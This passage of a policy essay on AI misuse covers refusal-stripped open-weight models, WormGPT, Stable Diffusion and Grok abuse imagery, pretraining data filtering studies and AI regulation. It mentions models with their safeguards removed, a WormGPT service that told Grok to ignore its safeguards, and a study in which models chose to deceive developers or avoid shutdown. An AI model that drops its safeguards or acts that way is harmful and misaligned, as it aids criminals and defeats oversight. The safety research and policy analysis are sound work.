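So far, the known violence has involved familiar weapons such as knives, guns and homemade bombs. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) treats the first major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack made possible by AI as still to come. It offers nine falsifiable predictions about how that attack might happen.

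### Stripped models

Models with their refusals removed are much easier to count than the crimes people commit with them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. The last tag is named after a popular tool for removing refusals. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories in September, but its count is probably higher mainly because it used broader criteria.

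Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model stripped of its refusals doesn't necessarily break that rule, since whoever stripped it may have had no such purpose. In early October the company took down a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. It left up others with similar descriptions and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one. The developer of the heretic tool says that stripping merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the result to everyone is different.

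These are warnings about what people might do. Documented crimes involving a stripped language model are hard to find. The tracker's totals don't separate stripped models from products, and in most cases where the tool is named, it is ChatGPT or another well-known chatbot.

There is better evidence that attackers use open-weight models with their trained refusals still in place. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to a Russian military intelligence group. The malware asked a finished version of Alibaba's Qwen, hosted on Hugging Face, for system commands and then ran them. These commands were routine, so the attackers apparently did not need a model with its refusals removed.

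Anthropic also found several people who ran their own models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's engineering help to the consultant but left the platform working. A Chinese military researcher connected targeting software to a privately hosted model, and a Russian freelance team designed attack drones that would carry a small language model on board. The report does not say whether anyone had removed these models' safeguards, and Anthropic learned of them only because the same people were using Claude.

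### Has anyone misused a base language model?

No public case appears to show someone committing a serious crime with a base language model that had received no further training. The threat reports and incident counts above include no such case. No major crime has been publicly traced to the leaked LLaMA models described in the previous section.

The closest recorded case to misuse of a base model is probably WormGPT, a chatbot that its developer advertised on criminal forums in 2023 as having no ethical limits. The security firm SlashNext reported that it was based on GPT-J, a base model released by the research group EleutherAI in 2021. The developer had reportedly trained it further on data about malware. When SlashNext tested it, WormGPT wrote a persuasive email pressing an employee to pay a fraudulent invoice.

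If that account is right, a criminal seller started from a base model but sold customers a chatbot that followed instructions. A thief with a stolen base model would probably do the same. However, GPT-J had only 6 billion weights, and an ordinary AI product can easily write a fraudulent email.

Later sellers took the easier approach of building on finished models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer services that used the WormGPT name. One ran on xAI's Grok, with instructions to ignore its safeguards, and the other ran on Mistral's Mixtral. In 2023 a seller who wanted a chatbot without refusals had reason to start with a base model, because few good open-weight chatbots existed. By 2025 there were many, so base models had lost most of that advantage.

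### Stable Diffusion and Grok

Image generation provides much clearer evidence about published weights. In August 2022, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The model had no refusal training. The accompanying software included a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off because it ran on their own computers.

In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Analysts selected 11,108 of them for assessment and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The foundation identified Stable Diffusion as the tool offenders favoured. It noted that they could legally download everything they needed and then generate as many images as they liked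 offline, with no chance of detection.

In May 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of abuse images. Instagram had reported his account after he allegedly sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy. Because the case was discovered through a social network's monitoring, someone who made the same images but kept them private might never have been caught.

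Grok shows that a finished product can cause this kind of harm on a very large scale. In late December 2025, xAI made it easy for users of the social network X to have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. Many asked it to undress women or put them in revealing clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days, and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

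The two sets of figures measure different things, so they cannot show which system has produced more abuse imagery. The foundation counted images on one forum that it judged criminal. The campaign group's estimate covers everything that Grok posted publicly in the period, and its definition of "sexualised" includes pictures of adults in swimwear, many of them legal. The foundation also found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that the makers said they had created with Grok. It reported that one user had then used a different AI tool to make something worse from such an image.

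The responses differed more clearly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened its own investigation two weeks later, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The fix was incomplete, since Reuters reporters could still get some sexualised images in February, but xAI could change the system for everyone at once.

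Runway, the company that published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from its Hugging Face page in August 2024. Anyone who already had a copy could keep using it.

The misuse of Stable Diffusion is the closest recorded case to widespread misuse of a base model, because Stable Diffusion was a pretrained model without trained refusals. But it is only partly comparable to a base language model. An image model learns from pictures paired with captions, so it can already turn a description into a picture when pretraining ends. Stable Diffusion therefore shows what can happen when published weights have a harmful ability that people can use immediately, whereas a base language model's abilities are harder to use immediately, particularly for long tasks.

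### What the counts leave out

A provider can search its records for misuse, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a private computer. Products also have far more users, so they would produce more cases even if each user were much less likely to do harm. As a rough rule,

recorded cases = number of users × share who misuse the model × share of misusers detected.

The figures below are invented, to show how misleading a simple count could be.

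| | Product | Privately run model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Share who misuse it | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| People who misuse it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of them detected | 20% | 1% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 1 |

In this example, the product has 200 times as many recorded cases of misuse as the private model but only ten times as many people misusing it, and each user of the private model is 100 times more likely to misuse it. No one knows the real values for either column. The number of stripped models on Hugging Face doesn't help much in estimating them, because one file may have a single curious user or thousands of users.

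Companies that look for misuse also differ in how much they detect. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse material in the United States, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025 alone. Bloomberg later reported that the total for 2025 exceeded a million and that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had been scanning data for AI training. Much of the increase therefore came from one company's search of its data, and is little evidence of how many people were using AI to make such images.

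Providers also miss misuse on their own services. The French-speaking activist spent a month using access keys stolen from paying customers, so the activity looked like theirs. The platform used by the virologists went through a service that kept no record of conversations. Anthropic's published cases are therefore a minimum even for Claude, and another company may appear to have less misuse only because it publishes no threat reports.

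A company may see misuse and still not prevent the harm. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooter who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan an attack. OpenAI's safety team had recommended action, but the company did not contact the local police.

The bias is probably smaller for violent attacks than for fraud or espionage. An attack is visible whichever model the attacker used, and police who seize a computer can find a model stored on it. If stripped models had played a part in many recent attacks, some evidence would probably have emerged by now. However, evidence might take years to become public, and investigators would find it only if they knew what to look for.

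Despite these gaps, the documented cases are enough to show that criminals, spies and violent extremists misuse finished products in spite of refusals, filters and monitoring. Stable Diffusion also shows that published weights can lead to serious crime even when the developer runs no service. Providers have the advantage of being able to cut off accounts and change their products, however many cases they catch, but the Mali platform shows that a ban may come after the product has already contributed to the misuse.

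The record can't show that products are more dangerous than stripped models, because both biases inflate the difference in the number of recorded cases. It also doesn't give a reliable misuse rate for either.

The lack of recorded cases involving base language models fits the earlier argument that most criminals would find a stripped model or a product easier to use. But the record would look much the same if a few capable groups were quietly training base models for their own purposes. Even a complete record would cover only the base models people could get, and companies have kept the strongest ones of 2026 in-house.

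## Can the base model itself be made less dangerous?

A provider's filters and account rules protect only the copies of a model that the provider runs, and a base model has had no refusal training. To make the base model itself safer, a developer has to change what the model learns. The main method is pretraining data filtering, which removes dangerous text before training starts. If it works, the model lacks the dangerous knowledge whether someone steals the weights, downloads them or uses them inside the company.

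### How filtering works

The developer first decides which subject is dangerous and collects examples of dangerous and harmless text. It uses them to build a classifier that gives every document a score s for how dangerous it appears. The developer then removes each document for which

s > t,

where t is a threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous text but also discards more ordinary biology or chemistry.

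Next, the developer pretrains a model from scratch on the remaining text. Researchers usually train a second model on the same amount of unfiltered text for comparison. They test both models on the dangerous subject, on closely related harmless subjects, and on unrelated ones. Some also train the filtered model further on the missing subject to see how long the knowledge gap lasts.

Filtering training data cannot change base models that developers have already published. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove knowledge after pretraining, but further training usually brings it back quickly.

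### The *Deep Ignorance* study

In the fullest public study, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, varying how they filtered the training data. The models had no instruction training, so the results are direct evidence about base models.

The filter had up to two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of scientific terms, which another AI model had drawn from papers on dual-use biology. About 92% of documents passed this check. A small classifier could then review the flagged documents and restore those it classified as harmless. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document. The "weak" filter used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of training (mid-training). Even when the team used both stages throughout,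 filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Random guessing gets 25% of the questions right.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main pretraining | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
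| Documents removed, last stage | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Dangerous biology, all options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, each answer judged alone | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when they evaluated each answer separately. They scored higher when shown all the options, probably in part because the wording contained clues. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

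The researchers then trained the models on text about dual-use biology to try to restore the knowledge. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the post-training methods used for comparison. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training in absolute terms, about 0.05% of the text used in pretraining. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The researchers think finding good text to train on may be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. As a precaution, they did not publish the text they had removed. A novice might well be unable to replace it, but a state weapons laboratory would probably have better material already.

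### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published the same month, targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers compared six types of classifier. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost too much to run on all the training data, so they chose a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data.

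Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a reduction of one third, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

They found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, code or prose at this threshold. The mathematics results were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others.

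The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues also left open whether further training would restore the removed knowledge. Choosing a classifier is also hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done best at sorting artificial test documents, but when they added it as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered one.

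Companies disclose little about the filtering they do for released models. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that they are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. OpenAI does say it filtered the data for gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Some developers have filtered less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information, but postpones filters for individual harms until future models.

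### Larger models and finer filters

Dangerous passages can appear in otherwise useful documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens instead of discarding whole documents. Their models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show truly dangerous abilities, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in. They tested two versions of the method, one that ignored the medical tokens when adjusting the weights during training and another that also hid those tokens from the model.

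They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing power used to train the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

For the largest model, hiding the tokens gave a slowdown by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. The filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It became slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject that Rathi and Radford wanted to keep, but they detected no loss in other fields.

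Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. This trend may not continue to the frontier. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past a filter. Even at small scale, a slight increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, keep the dangerous text in the training data but try to confine what the model learns from it. They gave a model separate small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on each subject always trained that subject's module, but only sometimes trained the rest of the model. Deleting a module left a model much like one trained on data with that subject filtered out. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module reduced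 ability in its subject more as the models got larger, while other abilities changed little.

A developer could use this method to publish a version without the virology module and give approved laboratories the complete one. It would still have to guard the complete version, since anyone who stole it would get every module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a similar method by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, the method balanced removing biology and keeping other knowledge better than filtering did.

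Another approach aims to make it harder to teach the model dangerous knowledge through fine-tuning. *DETER* (2026) uses the text that a filter would discard to suppress the dangerous subject during pretraining. Resistance to fine-tuning could matter more than a lower initial score, because an attacker with the weights can keep training the model.

### *Alignment Pretraining*

Developers can also change pretraining text to influence how a model behaves. Novels, news stories and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI. They gave the base models 4,174 situations, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action.

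Artificial documents about AI systems in similar circumstances were written for about two thirds of the situations. None were written for the rest, to test whether the effect would spread to them.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
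| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, although the good examples made up only about 1% of the training text. Part of the difference remained after all the models went through the same post-training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The method lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

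This result is promising for preventing misalignment, but it is not evidence about misuse. The situations tested, for example, whether an AI would deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, not whether it would help a criminal. A model might choose well in all of them and still know how to make a dangerous virus. Someone with the base weights could also have it continue a scientific paper, with no AI assistant in the text.

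Filtering training data is also less reliable for changing a model's behaviour than for removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that when other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model can learn to comply with harmful requests from almost any text, while precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents.

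### Evo 2

People use some models in their pretrained form, so developers can't rely on a chatbot's refusals to make them safe. Evo 2, for example, learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Biologists can use it to predict or generate DNA, or study its internal activity. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) used that activity to look for signs of biological hazards in DNA samples.

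Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested leaving out data on protein models with up to 3 billion weights. Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations, but models trained without viral proteins got only 36% of that improvement for viruses, compared with 99% for everything else. These tests measured predictions, not the ability to cause harm. Leaving out data was not a dependable safeguard by itself in later tests of the protein models, or in tests of Evo 2 reported in Scale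 Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controlling access to the models or to the missing data may also be necessary.

### Knowledge from outside

A model can still use information that was filtered out of its training data if it can look that information up. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. AI agents can often find such passages themselves by searching the web, and Wallace and colleagues let gpt-oss browse the web when they trained it for their worst-case study.

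O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if people can find the same information with a search engine. This is convincing for simple facts but less so for difficult papers, because a capable model could explain them to a novice who could find them but not understand them.

They also combined filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text. This made it harder for the model to use a passage it was given, though none of the defences withstood every attack they tried. Rathi and Radford add that a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge must reason at length instead, which gives a provider's monitoring more to detect. Such monitoring would help with a deployed product but not with a stolen base model running on the thief's own computers.

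A model might also work out missing facts from related ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of information. It treats as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text in practice. This may be the most serious uncertainty for a frontier model, which could be much better at such inferences than any model in these studies.

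### Honest users and lost ability

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company decided against filtering training data to reduce the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Removing only directly relevant information had relatively little effect. Wei expected that a strong effect would require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Vaccine researchers, for example, need some of the same knowledge as people who want to make biological weapons. Anthropic preferred classifiers on the finished product, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

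Wei did not publish the experiments behind this judgement, so outsiders can't tell how good the filters were or how much ability the models lost. One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers responded that their own models had become much worse at the dangerous questions with no notable loss in ordinary college biology. Both accounts may be right, because a filter can leave a model's knowledge of basic biology intact while making it much less useful for advanced research, which neither WMDP-Bio nor a college exam tests.

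Proponents such as Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and giving trusted users a version later trained on the missing material. The developer would not have to train this second version from scratch, because training on that material restores much of the ability fairly early. This would suit a company that sells access to its models, though the company would still have to protect the second version from theft.

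Filtering out data could also make a model worse at unrelated subjects. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models, if trained for long enough, can benefit even from text that developers normally discard as low quality. It studied filters for quality rather than danger, so its evidence here is indirect. The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* did not lower overall performance on general tests, but nobody has published a similar comparison for a frontier model.

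Filtering also lets developers decide what information a model learns. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods could suppress political views or information about historical events. Publishing what a filter removes would make such censorship easier to detect, but a detailed account could help people find the dangerous material. A developer could at least publish the categories it filters and the share of documents it removes.

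### Skills that filtering can't isolate

Filtering is much less promising for abilities that depend on general skills. A developer could leave out manuals on attacking computers, but a model trained on enough ordinary code might still learn to find security flaws. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defence.

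Roland and colleagues isolated some knowledge of cybersecurity in a module, but they trained that module on cybersecurity research papers and the rest of the model on ordinary code. They measured how well the model predicted cybersecurity text and did not test whether it could break into a computer. Filtering the pretraining data also would not prevent post-training from adding much of the reliability that a long attack requires.

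### Which misuse filtering could reduce

Filtering narrows the gap between a base model and the product made from it by reducing what the safeguards have to hold back. In the earlier example of the safety gap, a model answered 80% of dangerous questions correctly, and removing its safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95%. If filtering cut its accuracy to 40%, the gap would fall by half:

0.40 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.36, compared with 0.72 before.

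How much of this is achievable depends on the kind of misuse:

| Misuse | Likely effect of filtering | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Useful for specialised knowledge; uncertain for advanced models | Relevant text is fairly rare, but overlaps with medical research |
| Chemical and nuclear weapons | Possibly useful, with less public evidence | Some of the knowledge is specialised, and Anthropic's test covered these subjects only as part of a broader set |
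| Cyberattacks | Probably small | Ordinary programming teaches many of the same skills |
| Phishing, fraud and propaganda | Very small | The model needs only to write well and sound convincing |

The value of filtering training data also depends on the likely attacker, since it would probably delay a state only briefly but might stop a novice. Filtering is most useful for base models that developers intend to publish. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* points out that refusals and input filters have a plausible chance of working only behind an interface the developer monitors, so for a published base model, even a limited barrier in the weights is worth the small effort of building it.

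## Should duties attach to the model or to the product?

A developer has to filter training data before pretraining starts and protect the weights from theft as soon as they exist. A law that takes effect when a product goes on sale comes too late to require either. Suppose a company finishes pretraining in January and starts selling a chatbot built from the model in July. If the law covers only products, the company has no duties for six months, although employees, contractors and thieves may be able to access the model. A law that covers models would apply in January, but it might also apply to a university that publishes a base model for research.

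METR's recommendations call for duties in January, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mostly supports duties on whoever runs or uses the model later. Existing laws mix the two approaches.

### Models and systems in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A base model on its own therefore counts as a model, while a deployed product counts as a system that contains one.

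The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform many different tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The definition does not depend on refusals or filters, so a capable base model could qualify. A company might still argue that a base model does not perform tasks competently if its output often goes off topic.

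A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, which reproduces an explanatory passage from the Act, lists direct download as one way to do this. A company that releases a base model for free can therefore take on many of the same duties as one that sells access to a chatbot.

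Before that point, the definition exempts models used for "research, development or prototyping activities". A developer might claim this exemption for an internal model it never plans to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The claim would be weaker if staff also used the model for the company's ordinary work.

The Act applies earlier to the most powerful models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, which could be while pretraining is still running. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

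A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. Its second draft, which Bowen and colleagues quote, required developers to compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Its safety chapter commits developers to giving independent evaluators the most capable version on the market and, if one exists, a version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. Evaluators get this access after launch, and neither version is a base model.

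The Code's security commitments cover a model throughout its life, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They exempt any model less capable than one people can already download. This exemption is based on marginal risk, and it means every strong open-weight release reduces the number of private models that companies must guard.

### California and internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 deals more directly with models inside a company. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls it the first American law on frontier AI safety. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

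The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a company a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Because the definition includes storage and use, a model can pose a catastrophic risk before it has any customers, as METR argued.

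The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition may therefore exclude attacks that a criminal closely directs, which are a common form of misuse.

California requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally", and how it secures "unreleased model weights". The company must also send the state a summary of how it assessed catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A California Legislature analysis of the bill notes that legislators dropped an earlier requirement to publish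 risk assessments for internal models. State officials can see the summaries, but outside researchers cannot check them.

California's law lets companies set most of their own requirements. It does not specify how secure model weights must be, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to need a framework. A company must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so it might not have to tell California if a foreign state secretly copied a base model.

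Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying". A developer that publishes a very large base model must issue a public report on it. If the developer is a large company, the report must include summaries of its risk assessments. The law doesn't forbid publication, whatever the assessments find. Giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so access like that of Anthropic's 50,000 contractors would not by itself have required a public report.

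### Two American orders

President Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), came closest to treating the model itself as the hazard. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of weights, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It also covers models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. Models meet the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards".

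Under the last two provisions, a base model that needed only a little more training to do dangerous work could count, and a company could not avoid the definition by adding refusals and filters. Developers had to report to the government their plans to train such models, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, 2026).

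Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on developers to take part voluntarily. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after classified tests of cyber ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press reports that a draft in May had allowed 90 days. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

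A developer could submit a base model under this order but does not have to. The tests also cover only cyber ability. There is stronger evidence that base models already have dangerous knowledge, including of biology, than that they can carry out the long agentic tasks involved in serious cyberattacks, so these tests might miss the main danger in a base model.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) considers the order's structure workable but says it needs to be mandatory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the order gives officials broad discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not published the framework by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

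The table compares the rules by the moment at which they begin to matter.

| Moment | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | 2023 US order (revoked) | June 2026 US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer notifies the Commission if it expects to pass 10^25 operations | Company becomes a frontier developer | Developer reports its plans | Developer may ask whether the model qualifies |
| Possession of weights | Security duties for the most powerful models bound for the market | Large developers publish their security practices | Developer reports who holds the weights and how it protects them | No duty |
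| Internal use | Unclear for models the company never markets | Large developers send the state confidential summaries | No separate duty | No duty |
| Publication of weights | Main duties begin, if the activity is commercial | Public report | Developer has already reported its test results | Voluntary access beforehand |
| Sale | Main duties begin | Public report | Developer has already reported its test results | Voluntary access beforehand |

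California's rules may not last in their current form. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

### What developers do before deployment

The companies' own safety frameworks also start duties at different points. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field, and requires them during development only at the next level, "Critical". Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 bases security levels for weights on what a model can do. It calls for a safety review before an outside launch and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, before large-scale internal use. Anthropic's 2025 policy had one standard for protecting weights and another for use, whether by customers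 or its own staff.

All three approaches depend on someone noticing that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies mostly run the tests that decide this on models that have had post-training, after the base weights have already existed for weeks or months. A company can protect those weights in time only if it forecasts what the finished model will be able to do, or gives every new base model strong security from the start.

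On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining will now start in January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The company is therefore restricting itself before training, before some internal use and before general release.

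*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is a very small effect, but the estimate covers only when dangerous models will arrive. It doesn't capture the benefit if Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its systems, which would make the next base model harder to steal from the outset. However, no law required the delay, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

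### Withdrawing a product

The strongest action any government has taken against a language model concerned access to a product. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to the models because officials had reportedly found ways around their safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

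Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the department then told Anthropic it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026) treats the controls as unprecedented. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the department later lifted the controls and access began returning on 1 July.

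This worked because customers had never received the models. It also cut off American customers whom the order did not target, and it would not have stopped a thief who already had a copy of the weights.

Once weights are published, a government could only order the developer to take down its own copy. The EU Act has the same limitation. It defines the recall of a system partly as "disabling the use" of it, and the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider cannot disable copies on other people's computers. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk from open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, the clearest of which is the decision to publish.

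American policy has mostly not regulated that decision. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights, but it excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as the law firm King & Spalding explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. That August, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

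An article in Tech Policy Press argues that government safety reviews need to cover open-weight models and that models that fail should be banned. It answers the objection that criminals would download a banned model anyway by comparing it to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. The comparison is fair for an unpublished model, because a ban could prevent the first copy from getting out. It is much weaker after publication, since copying a file is far easier than making a gun. An American ban also would not stop a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI from publishing its next model.

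### Duties on hosts

Even if nobody can take back published weights, governments could still regulate the companies that help people use them. Sites such as Hugging Face distribute the files, some companies run open-weight models for customers, and cloud providers rent out the processors.

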